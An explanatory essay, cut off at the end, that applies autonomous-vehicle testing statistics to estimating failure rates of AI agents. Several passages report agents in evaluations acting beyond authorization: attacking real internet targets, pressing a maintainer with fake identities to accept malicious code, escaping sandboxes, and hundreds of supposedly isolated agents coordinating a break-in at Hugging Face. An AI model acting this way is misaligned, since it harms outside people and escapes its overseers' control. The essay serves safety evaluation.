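# Scenario-based safety validation of autonomous vehicles as a precedent for testing AI agents

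## Why a failure rate in tests is not a failure rate in use

Scenario-based safety validation judges automated vehicles by what they do in chosen driving situations, such as a truck braking hard ahead or a child stepping out from between parked cars. Engineers turned to it because the direct method, driving until there are enough crashes to estimate a rate, takes too long. Developers of AI agents have a similar difficulty. They want to know how often an agent will do something seriously wrong after release, but much of their evidence comes from tests designed to provoke such behavior.

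An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle in place of a human. No such system drives everywhere, so its makers state an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions they designed it for. A robotaxi's domain might cover the streets of one city and exclude snow. A scenario describes a situation in which engineers can test the system, including the starting conditions and how other road users behave. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes logical scenarios, which give ranges of values (for example, a car cuts in at a distance of 5 to 30 meters), from concrete scenarios, which fix every value so that a tester can run them.

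An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. Misbehavior here means an action by an agent that meets a stated definition of unwanted conduct, such as deceiving the user or exceeding its authorization. The definition must be stated because misbehavior is harder to identify than a crash, and two people reading the same transcript can disagree about whether it occurred. "Failure" means either a crash or an instance of misbehavior. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of activity, and this denominator may be measured in miles, hours, tasks or conversation turns.

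### The exposure identity

One piece of arithmetic connects tests with use:

**rate in use = sum, over all situations, of (exposure to the situation × probability of failure in that situation)**

Exposure is how often a situation occurs per unit of real use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vehicle meets a sudden cut-in once every 100 miles and crashes in one of every 100,000 cut-ins. Cut-ins then contribute one crash per 10 million miles. The vehicle's crash rate is the sum of the contributions from every situation it meets. If use is measured in tasks instead of miles, and each task belongs to exactly one class, then each class's exposure is its share of all tasks, and the shares add up to one. The sum of the classes' contributions is then the probability that a task drawn at random from real use contains a failure. Zhao and colleagues derive this version from the law of total probability,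 with the scenario as their unit.

The identity is true by definition as long as the classes do not overlap and leave nothing out. The difficulty is estimating its terms. Tests can supply the failure probabilities but not the exposures. The operational design domain does not help much either, since it sets out which conditions may occur but not how often. Somebody has to observe real use to measure those frequencies.

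The failure probability for each class is also hard to estimate from tests. A class such as "unusual tasks" has thousands of different members, and the probability used in the sum should be an average over them, weighted by how often each arises in use. Testers seldom choose cases in those proportions. Zhao and colleagues note that, within a logical scenario, engineers normally generate concrete cases from a more efficient distribution, for instance with an optimization algorithm that searches for failures. The share of failures among those cases will usually be too high for the class as a whole until someone corrects for the selection.

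### A worked example

Suppose an agent performs 100,000 tasks in real use, of which 90,000 are routine, 9,990 are unusual and 10 are extreme. A tester runs 1,000 representative tests from each class and sees no failures in the routine tests, 2 in the unusual ones and 300 in the extreme ones.

| Class | Tasks per 100,000 in use | Failures in 1,000 tests | Estimated failures per 100,000 tasks | Upper 95% bound for the class |
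|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90,000 | 0 | 0 | 270 |
| Unusual | 9,990 | 2 | 20 | 63 |
| Extreme | 10 | 300 | 3 | 3.2 |

Pooling the tests gives 302 failures in 3,000, or about 10%. Weighting each class by its exposure gives about 23 failures per 100,000 tasks, or 0.023%, which is more than 400 times lower. No standard factor can correct the pooled figure, because it depends on the tester's choices. With 100 extreme tests instead of 1,000, and the same share of failures among them, the pooled rate would have been about 1.5% for the same agent.

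Most of the uncertainty comes from the class in which nothing went wrong. Zero failures in 1,000 tests do not show that the routine failure probability is zero. If it were 3 in 1,000, a series of 1,000 independent tests would still come out clean about 5% of the time, which is why statisticians take 3/1,000 as the upper 95% bound. Over 90,000 routine tasks that bound allows 270 failures, more than ten times the whole estimate of 23. The extreme class, meanwhile, produced 300 of the 302 failures that the tester saw, and its contribution is certain to within a few tenths of a failure. (The three bounds do not add up to a 95% bound on the total, since the classes are unlikely to sit at their limits all at once.)

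So if the aim was to estimate a rate, the tester ran too many extreme tests and too few routine ones. Moving 900 of the extreme tests to the routine class would have lowered the routine bound from 270 to about 140, provided the added tests also produced no failures. The estimate for the extreme class would then have been less precise, somewhere between 2 and 4 failures per 100,000 tasks.

Errors in exposure also affect the estimate. If extreme tasks make up 100 of every 100,000 tasks instead of 10, the estimate rises from 23 to 50 without a change in any test result. A share of 10 in 100,000 is hard to measure, and a situation nobody has thought of has no measured share. The sum also gives every failure equal weight. If failures in extreme tasks do most of the lasting damage, a tester would have to repeat the calculation for severe failures alone.

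### Why testers choose hard cases anyway

The most important events in driving are very rare per mile. The United States has about one traffic death for every 100 million miles, and according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Ordinary driving is still a valuable test because situations arise in their real proportions. Failures divided by miles is therefore already a rate in use, at least for the roads and period in question, and nobody has to estimate separately how often each situation arises. Zhao and colleagues call this mile-based testing and treat it as random sampling from the real-use distribution, the probabilities with which situations arise in actual driving.

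In the small example, suppose the tester had instead drawn 3,000 tasks at random from real use. The estimates above imply 0.7 failures on average and an even chance of seeing none. Seeing none would have put an upper bound of 100 failures per 100,000 tasks on the overall rate, which is better than the 270 that the equal split could not rule out for routine tasks alone. But the tester would most likely not have drawn any extreme tasks, and with no failures would have had nothing to repair.

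Hard tests help developers find faults to repair. Software engineers have long distinguished testing to find faults from testing to assess a finished product, and Zhao and colleagues place scenario-based testing nearer to the former. Its results can mislead if someone treats them as an assessment. Even if testers have covered every class of situation on their list, the remaining risk is unknown, because coverage measures which situations they have tried but not how often each one occurs.

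Fixing many faults may not make a product much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems by E. Adams, who found that over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which causes a failure once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Engineers could fix many of these and barely lower the failure rate in use. Hard tests may not even find the important faults sooner. In a simple model, one fault is confined to one of *n* scenario classes, and scenario-based tests are spread evenly over the classes. These tests find the fault sooner than random driving if the faulty class makes up much less than 1/*n* of real use, but later if it makes up much more.

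### What to divide by

AI agents pose a problem even before exposure is considered, because they have no unit as well established as the mile is for vehicles. Tests run in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, illustrate this. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tested seven models in a total of 122 runs on two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a security challenge. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations, and the institute counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

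The same test results can be expressed as three different rates. Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. Nineteen actions in 122 runs is 0.16 per run. The security company NeuralTrust puts the transcripts at more than 212,000 messages, which would make about 9 actions per 100,000 messages. A reader who saw only the last rate would probably worry much less than one who saw the first.

Zhao and colleagues treat the choice of unit as the first step in any statistical inference, because each unit brings assumptions. Models of failures per trip or per scenario usually treat each trip or scenario as an independent trial with the same chance of failure, while models of failures per mile usually assume a steady rate. The institute's runs fit neither description. The actions clustered, and most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. An agent also left accounts and instructions on a public site, where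 later agents found and used them, so the runs were not independent.

The models also failed at different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) contained an unsanctioned action, compared with 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%) and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. The 8.2% is an average over the mix of models the institute chose, and a different mix would have given a different figure.

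None of these numbers is a failure rate in deployment. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, as it commonly did to measure a model's maximum capability. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, found attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" with open internet access and no filters. In terms of the identity, he thinks the failure probability in this situation was high. To get its contribution to the deployment failure rate, that probability must be multiplied by the exposure, the share of tasks in deployment that create such a situation, which nobody knows. If one task in 1,000 put Mythos 5 in comparable conditions, a failure probability of 21% would contribute 210 failing tasks per million.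 If one task in a million did, it would contribute about 0.2. UK AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but adds that it cannot yet say how likely the behavior is in other contexts.

A model's failure rate can vary widely from one test to another. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Mythos 5, assessed four other incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It then built simulations with some of the same features. In one, the model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine but could not do so within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. In coding tasks that tempted the model to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it works, the rates were 59% and 0%. In a simplified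 copy of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on the model-hosting company Hugging Face, both models' rates were 0%.

Mythos 5's misbehavior rate ranged from 0% to 82% across these simulations, although the percentages are not strictly comparable because each simulation counted a different kind of misbehavior. Anthropic warns that the figures from the first exercise are probably too high even for that exercise, because an automated auditor was trying to draw out the harmful actions. The company also does not know the exposure, meaning how often the conditions behind those actions, such as an impossible task or an unclear authorization, arise in deployment.

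The rate of real incidents also depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs. That is about 4 runs per 100,000 transcripts. After a fourth incident came to light, the company searched about 481 million transcripts, including training environments and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. It found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and nothing else as severe. The rate fell to 1.5 runs per 100 million transcripts, nearly 3,000 times lower, although the models had not become any safer. Most of the difference comes from the transcripts the company added, and its first pass flagged only 9.2 million of the 481 million for signs of internet access. Neither rate describes ordinary use, because neither set of transcripts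 is a sample of it.

According to Anthropic, building evaluations that give a representative picture of how a system behaves in deployment is an open research problem. Some developers have begun to try deployment simulation, which replays the openings of real past conversations or tasks with a new model so that situations occur in roughly their real proportions. Researchers on automated driving have worked on the problem for longer, and their methods supply different parts of the identity. Recordings of ordinary driving give exposures, and scenario databases give the list of situations. Importance sampling corrects for a deliberate excess of dangerous cases, and near misses stand in for crashes too rare to observe. All these methods rest on assumptions, and some are so natural on the road that engineers may not think to state them, such as the assumption that a vehicle does not drive differently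 because it is in a test. The question for each method is therefore what must be true for it to yield a rate, and whether that is true of AI agents.

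## How many miles, or tasks, would prove a low failure rate

Counting failures in ordinary use measures the failure rate directly, but it takes a great deal of use. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles an automated fleet would have to drive to prove a low failure rate, using American drivers' 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark.

### Three calculations

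Suppose the fleet has had no deaths at all. If the chance of a death in any one mile is F, the chance of a mile without one is R = 1 − F, and the chance of n such miles in a row is Rⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the distance at which a fleet no safer than the benchmark would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. With C for the confidence, that means 1 − C = Rⁿ, and so

**n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)**

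For 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and C = 0.95, the formula gives the 275 million miles quoted earlier. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. When F is small and C = 0.95, n is about 3/F, the rule used to get the bound of 3 in 1,000 in the worked example above.

The 95% confidence level means that a fleet no safer than human drivers would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a fleet which has passed is safe. Many safer fleets would also fail. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have about a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance.

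Any real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, so Kalra and Paddock also calculate how far it must drive to estimate its fatality rate from the deaths observed. A count of x rare, independent failures has a standard deviation of about √x, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96√x, or 1.96/√x as a share of the count. Reducing that share to 20% takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, failures. At the human fatality rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years to drive. A safer fleet would have to drive further, because it needs the same number of failures for the same precision.

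A regulator may only want to know whether the fleet is safer than human drivers. For that comparison the formula is

**n = λ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (H − λ))²**

where H is the human death rate and λ is the fleet's true rate. Setting z₁ to 1.645 keeps the risk of wrongly declaring the fleet safer at 5%. Setting z₂ to 0.842 gives a fleet that really is safer an 80% chance of proving it. If the fleet's rate is 20% below the human one, at 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years. Over that distance one would expect about 124 deaths with human drivers and 99 with the fleet, a gap just wide enough to stand out from chance. Kalra and Paddock also give a figure of 5 billion miles, which corresponds to z₂ = 0, but at that distance a fleet that is 20% safer has only even odds of proving it. And because the difference H − λ is squared, small improvements are extremely expensive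 to demonstrate. An improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles.

These are low estimates, since the formula treats the human fatality rate as exactly known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and it could fall further while the test is running. Testing for more common events takes far fewer miles. A fleet could show that its rate of reported injuries is no higher than the human rate by driving 3.9 million miles without one. For reported crashes, it would need 1.6 million miles without a crash.

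### The same argument about software

Butler and Finelli had reached this conclusion about programs that control aircraft and reactors more than twenty years earlier, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A typical requirement was a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Running one copy of the program until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies side by side until one failed would still take 114 years.

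Some engineers hoped to prove a low failure rate faster by fixing each bug as it appeared, plotting the falling failure rate and extrapolating the curve. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend held, 23 fixes would bring the program to the required failure rate. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

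Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Engineers find and fix the most frequent faults early, so the remaining faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In their data from a command and control system, it took almost 12 times as much testing to make the average time between failures 3.6 times longer. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much damage that fault might do. The only way they see to regain confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

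### What the formulas take for granted

All of these calculations assume that every mile or task has the same probability of failure, independent of the others. This is often a fair approximation on the road, but it can be inaccurate in several ways.

The test miles must be representative. The human death rate that Kalra and Paddock use covers every kind of road and weather, and it includes motorcyclists, who die at a rate of about 23 per 100 million miles. Testing a fleet on city streets in mild weather measures its failure rate only under those conditions. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another, because engineers could not say how demanding an environment was. If one agent task in 100 belongs to a kind that the testers never tried, the agent could fail every task of that kind, and no number of clean tests on the other 99 would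 rule out those 10,000 failures per million tasks.

Failures must also be independent, or the effective sample is smaller than the number of runs. Suppose a tester reports 3 million tasks without a failure, but these are 30,000 different tasks run 100 times each. If repeats of a task always had the same result, the tester would have only 30,000 independent results, and the upper bound would be 100 failures per million tasks instead of 1. Real repeats vary somewhat, so the right bound lies between the two.

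Engineers have a strong motive to assume that failures are independent, because they can then multiply small probabilities to get tiny ones. In one design for critical software, separate teams write three versions of a program, which then vote on every output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in 10 billion hours. But if shared mistakes make two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure, as Butler and Finelli point out, and the engineers would go on believing the lower estimate. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than it predicted. Engineers may be tempted to multiply in the same way when one language model monitors another.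 If an agent misbehaves in one task out of 1,000 and its monitor misses one case in 1,000, multiplying gives one undetected failure per million tasks. That figure is correct only if the monitor does as well on the agent's actual misbehavior as it does on average.

The failure rate must also stay constant. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a company that tests in summer to predict the failure rate the following winter. Butler and Finelli note that if the rate varies over a mission, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time, which makes a test that was already too long even longer. For agents, the mix of tasks can shift within weeks as users discover what a new model is good at.

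Finally, the system must stay the same, which is probably the least realistic condition. No company would freeze its software for the 12.5 years that a hundred cars need to drive 275 million miles. Strictly speaking, every update resets the count to zero. Zhao, Salako and colleagues see one way around this for vehicles. If a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a controlled stop, prevents most serious failures, the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while the learned parts of the software change.

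### Using evidence from before the first mile

Kalra and Paddock's formula also ignores everything engineers know about a vehicle before it goes on the road. Zhao, Salako and colleagues propose a way to use that knowledge, called conservative Bayesian inference. In Bayesian statistics, a tester begins with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and revises it using the test results. This gives a probability that the failure rate is below a given bound, which is what many people wrongly take Kalra and Paddock's 95% to be. But when a test produces few or no failures, that probability depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and nobody can justify an exact shape.

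The conservative version therefore asks for only three numbers. One is an engineering goal ε, for example a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. Another is θ, the probability that the system already meets this goal. The third is a floor that no vehicle could beat, because a tire can burst however good the software is. Many priors fit these numbers, and the method uses whichever of them gives the lowest confidence in the result. For a fleet without deaths, that prior places probability θ exactly at the goal and all the rest just above p, the rate that the tester wants to rule out. The required distance is then approximately

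**n = (ln(C / (1 − C)) − ln(θ / (1 − θ))) / (p − ε)**

Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. That figure changes if we include prior confidence that the fleet's death rate is at least 100 times lower than the human rate. With 10% prior confidence, the fleet needs 476 million miles. With 50% it needs 273 million, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, with 90% it needs 69 million, and with 95% it needs none. The whole reduction in miles therefore comes from being more than 50% confident, before any driving, that the fleet is 100 times safer than people are.

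The dispute is then about θ rather than miles, and a developer has to justify its value. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, had no safety faults after long use. Simulation and formal checks on a safety subsystem simple enough to allow them can add to this evidence. Suitable evidence is not easy to find, though. Five years later, Zhao and colleagues still described the choice of priors for automated vehicles as an open problem that depends on the case.

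The method is also strict with developers who turn out to be wrong. No amount of failure-free driving can justify claiming a failure rate below ε, since the prior contains no information about lower rates. Deaths also greatly increase the mileage required. Suppose a fleet has had 43 deaths, roughly the number expected over 5 billion miles from a fleet 20% safer than human drivers. Even with 90% prior confidence in the goal, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles to support the claim that the fleet is 20% safer, about 16 times Kalra and Paddock's 5 billion.

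Updates can be handled in the same way. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million clean miles. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and the new version needs none of its own. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and if they are 80% confident, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's 69 million because the calculation for the old version started from a strong prior about its safety, while the engineers claim only that the new version is probably no worse than the old.

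*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends this approach with conservative confidence bounds for an assessor who doubts that each mile is independent of the next. In some cases, confidence that the system meets the required bound can approach certainty even after failures, as long as no two occurred in a row. Presumably isolated failures help because they are evidence against clustering, whereas a long run without failures might just be a lucky cluster of successes.

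### From miles to tasks

Nothing in the three formulas is specific to cars. The table applies them to agents, at three failure rates.

| Failure rate per task | Clean tasks needed to bound it (95%) | Tasks needed to estimate it to within 20% | Tasks needed to show a 20% improvement on it | Failures per day at 10 million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 96,000 | 124,000 | 10,000 |
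| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 96 million | 124 million | 10 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 96 billion | 124 billion | 0.01 |

Testers would need about 3 million tasks without a failure to establish a bound of one failure per million tasks. An agent that performs 10 million tasks a day could meet that bound and still fail ten times a day. That might be tolerable if the failures were misleading summaries, but not if they were deleted databases. To establish a bound of one failure a year at this volume, testers would need about 11 billion tasks without a failure.

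Agents are much easier than cars to test in large numbers because copies cost little and can run at the same time. If a task takes ten minutes, 10,000 copies can finish 3 million tasks in about 50 hours. Butler and Finelli calculated a similar speedup for a program that receives one input a day in use but can process each input in a tenth of a second during testing. Testing could show that it met their one-in-a-billion requirement in 1.3 years instead of a million. They did not expect this to help much, because systems that receive inputs rarely usually take longer to process each one, and because somebody also has to decide whether each answer is right.

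That second objection is serious for agents, because misbehavior may lie in one line of a very long transcript. If an automated judge catches only half of all failures, 3 million tasks without an alarm support a bound of two failures per million, and a bound of one per million requires 6 million tasks. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless task in 10,000 will also raise 300 false alarms in 3 million tasks, and people must then read those transcripts and agree on what they see. If the true failure rate is as low as one in a million, false alarms could outnumber real failures by a hundred to one.

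A low failure rate is harder to prove for long tasks. If a task has 1,000 steps, each with the same small chance of misbehavior, a rate of one failure per million tasks requires a rate of about one per billion steps. Short tests provide little evidence about whether that chance stays the same at step 900, after the agent has met obstacles and filled its working memory with its own earlier output. Long tasks also cost more to run and take longer to read, so the advantage of cheap copies shrinks for the work that companies most want to hand over.

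Agents are also updated often. A developer may replace a model within months, and can change an agent's behavior without changing the model, by rewriting its instructions or giving it a new tool. In two of the Anthropic simulations described above, Mythos 5.1 misbehaved far less often than Mythos 5, so the old version's results would have been a poor guide to the new one. If 3 million tasks take two days, a developer can repeat the test for each release, which no car company could do with 275 million miles. But the developer cannot repeat the work of finding out which tasks are representative as quickly.

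### Seven hundred agents, but not seven hundred trials

Running many copies of an agent at once helps only if the copies do not influence one another. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 communicated through a shared message board, and about 700 of those took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts. It cautions that its data lacks a small part of the activity and that it had to rely on AI agents, which are often unreliable, for much of the reading.

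If these 700 failures had been independent, the margin of error would be about 7% by Kalra and Paddock's formula. But the agents were clearly not independent. METR describes joint projects involving dozens or hundreds of them, and a single agent that handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to that agent. Many of the agents also started with the same problem, because flaws in the evaluation had made their tasks impossible.

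According to METR, the 700 agents that joined were the vast majority of those using the board on the afternoon of July 11, when the attack was under way. Many of the other 500 had probably stopped by then or had not yet arrived, so they should not all be counted as having declined. The overall rate of 58% (700 out of 1,200) therefore understates how likely an agent was to join if it was present.

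At the opposite extreme, an analyst could count the break-in as one event in one experiment. The 95% interval for a count of one runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the true rate of such events could be about 40 times lower than observed or more than five times higher. If the question is how often agents in an evaluation like this will find each other and act together, that range reflects the uncertainty much better than a 7% margin does. The transcripts contain more information than a single event, since they record how individual agents behaved after finding the board. But they come from one set of circumstances, and nobody can tell from them how often those circumstances will recur.

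Dependence between agents also weakens the evidence from a clean record. Suppose a developer had run 20,000 agents in a similar evaluation without incident. If the agents were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 in 20,000, or 0.015%. For a failure that depends on the agents finding one another, the whole evaluation is a single clean trial, which excludes only probabilities above 95%. Dependence can also concentrate failures in deployment. At 10 million tasks a day, a rate of one failure per million tasks could mean ten unrelated failures every day, or one incident a year with 3,650 failures.

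The break-in also shows a risk in the Bayesian shortcut. An agent's closest equivalent to a car's emergency-stop subsystem is the software around it, such as the sandbox, the permission checks and the barriers between copies. Engineers can verify much of this by conventional methods, and a developer could offer it as grounds for a high θ. With 90% prior confidence that the failure rate is 100 times below one in a million, about 750,000 clean tasks would suffice instead of 3 million. But OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, and the incident would have proved wrong anyone who had put 90% confidence in that isolation before July.

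## Recording ordinary use to learn which situations occur

Serious crashes are too rare to count quickly, but the situations that lead to them are common. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) estimates that an average American would have to drive for 38 years to have one police-reported crash. The same person probably sees another car cut in ahead almost every day. Researchers can therefore measure exposure to these situations by recording ordinary driving, even if nothing goes wrong. They call these recordings naturalistic driving data, because the drivers receive no instructions and nobody from the study rides with them.

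### Instruments in ordinary cars

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran the first large study of this kind, the 100-Car study, in and around Washington, DC (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006, *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, Phase II*). The researchers fitted 100 cars with video cameras, accelerometers, GPS and radar that measured the distance to vehicles ahead and behind. They hid the radar behind plastic license plates so that other drivers would not notice it. The drivers owned 78 of the cars, and the rest were leased. Each car recorded for about a year, and together they covered about 2 million miles. The drivers seemed to forget about the equipment within the first hour.

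The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) repeated this on a much larger scale. According to the Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?*, more than 3,500 volunteers in six states drove about 35 million miles over three years.

A third American program, the Safety Pilot in Ann Arbor, Michigan, had logged 34.9 million miles from 2,842 vehicles by April 2015. Zhao, Lam and colleagues searched its data for cut-ins, in which another car changed lanes into the space ahead of the recording vehicle, and found 403,581. Only 98 of the vehicles had the equipment that tracks lane markings and measures the distance to a car changing lanes. If those 98 drove an average share of the miles, they covered about 1.2 million, which works out to one cut-in every 3 miles. Using the mileage of all 2,842 vehicles would give one cut-in every 86 miles and underestimate crashes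 from cut-ins by a factor of 29, however well the autonomous vehicle had been tested.

Researchers can also film traffic from drones or the roadside. A recording car records only its own surroundings, whereas drone footage such as highD, a dataset from German highways, shows every vehicle on a stretch of road, including one that cuts in. The drivers need not know they are being filmed. But the stretch is only a few hundred meters long, so the footage does not show what a driver does over a whole trip or how much driving takes place on roads of that kind.

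### From a recording to a distribution

The 100-Car study recorded roughly 43,000 hours of driving, too much for anyone to watch in full, so software searched the sensor data for signs of trouble. It flagged all braking or acceleration of 0.6 g or more, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Between 0.5 and 0.6 g, it flagged only events with a time to collision of four seconds or less, meaning that the car would hit the vehicle ahead within four seconds if neither changed speed. Between 0.4 and 0.5 g, the gap to that vehicle also had to be 100 feet or less.

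Trained analysts then watched a 90-second clip around each flag. The researchers had hoped to find thresholds that missed fewer than 10% of real events and kept false alarms below 30%, but ordinary drivers brake and steer too variably for that, so they kept the thresholds loose. The analysts viewed more than 110,000 clips to confirm 10,548 events. Software could not replace the analysts because a car's movements in a near-crash were often indistinguishable from those in everyday driving. The analysts' judgments matched an expert's in 88% of cases on average.

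The SHRP 2 researchers similarly ran a dozen search algorithms on 5.5 million trip files and checked the results by hand, according to the *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*. The braking-based algorithm had the highest share of valid events. The researchers confirmed 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes, but *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods* reports more than 1,900 crashes and 6,900 near-crashes for the same study. The difference presumably reflects how thoroughly analysts had searched by the time of each report and what they counted. An exposure taken from such a database is therefore the frequency of events that analysts found and that met their definition.

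Cut-ins are easier to define. Zhao, Lam and colleagues measure each one at the moment the other car's center line crosses the lane marking. The 403,581 cases are those in which both cars are moving at 2 to 40 meters per second and the gap between them is 0.1 to 75 meters. To build their model, they keep only the 173,692 cases in which the gap was closing. They describe each of these with three numbers: the other car's speed, the gap R, and the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap divided by the closing speed.

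Small gaps (R) and short times to collision (TTC) are dangerous, so the researchers worked with the reciprocals, 1/R and 1/TTC. This puts the dangerous cases in the long right-hand tail of each distribution, a shape that standard curves can describe. The researchers used software to compare 17 types of curve. They chose a Pareto distribution for 1/R and an exponential distribution for 1/TTC, whose average falls as speed rises.

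Researchers can now generate as many realistic cut-ins as they like. For each one, they draw the other car's speed from the recorded speeds, draw 1/R and 1/TTC from the fitted curves, and calculate the closing speed and the speed of the vehicle under test. For example, if the gap (R) is 20 meters and the time to collision (TTC) is 5 seconds, the closing speed is 4 meters per second. If the other car is traveling at 25 meters per second, the vehicle under test must be traveling at 29 meters per second.

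Two curves can fit the recordings almost equally well and still give very different chances of a dangerous cut-in. For 1/TTC, the fits of a Pareto curve and an exponential one differed by only 0.23% in the statistical criterion, and the researchers chose the exponential for simplicity. But the fit depends mostly on the harmless cut-ins that make up nearly all of the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1/TTC averages 0.05 per second (equivalent to a TTC of 20 seconds). The exponential curve then gives a cut-in a chance of about 1 in 485 million of leaving less than one second to collision. A Pareto curve with the same average and a slightly heavier tail (a shape parameter of 0.1) gives about 1 in 120,000, which is 4,000 times as high. Among 173,692 recorded cut-ins, one would expect one or two such cases under the Pareto curve and none under the exponential. The recordings could hardly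 show which curve is right, although the crash estimate might depend on it.

### What the recordings leave out

Even the largest studies contain few serious crashes. At the national rate, SHRP 2's 35 million miles would include about a third of a fatal crash on average. The 100-Car study recorded 82 crashes, but only 15 led to a police report, and 49 were light contacts such as a wheel hitting a curb. Engineers can use such data to learn how often drivers brake hard, but to estimate a death rate from that, they need a model that relates hard braking to deaths.

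The data also depend on who was driving, where and when. Virginia Tech (2005) reports that the 100-Car study had no drivers aged 16 to 17 or over 75, little rural driving, and fewer SUVs and light trucks than the national average. To see more crashes, the researchers also recruited young people and people who drove a lot. The study had 15 police-reported crashes in 2 million miles, compared with four to eight at the national rate, depending on whether a collision between two cars counts once or twice. Analysts can give more weight to a group that is too small in the sample, as pollsters do, but they can't correct for a missing group this way.

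A few drivers can also skew the data. Dingus and colleagues identified four who had exceptionally many events per mile. These four drove about 2% of the recorded miles but had 11% of the near-crashes. One woman had 56 near-crashes and 456 lesser incidents in under 20,000 miles. She was one of only four women aged 35 to 44 in the study, so an estimate of how women that age drive would largely describe her. The recording period also matters, because the study predates the modern smartphone and the handheld devices that distracted drivers were mostly cell phones, with a few electronic organizers.

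A more basic problem for automated vehicles is that all these recordings show people reacting to human drivers. Drivers look at the gap when deciding whether to cut in, so an automated vehicle that leaves a longer gap than most people do will probably attract more cut-ins, though less dangerous ones. Some drivers may push in ahead of a robotaxi because they expect it to give way. The Ann Arbor model can't represent either effect, because it sets the speed of the vehicle under test from the recorded statistics instead of letting the vehicle's software choose it. The 100-Car study suggests that exposure can change even when the driver stays the same, since people who switched between their own car and a leased one had more events per mile in the leased one.

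The two factors in the exposure identity are not fully separate, because changing the vehicle can change how often situations arise as well as its probability of failure in each one. This effect is probably small enough to ignore for a new braking system in an otherwise ordinary car. Engineers can check whether it is also small for a self-driving vehicle only by recording again once the vehicle is on the road.

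### Replaying conversations with a new model

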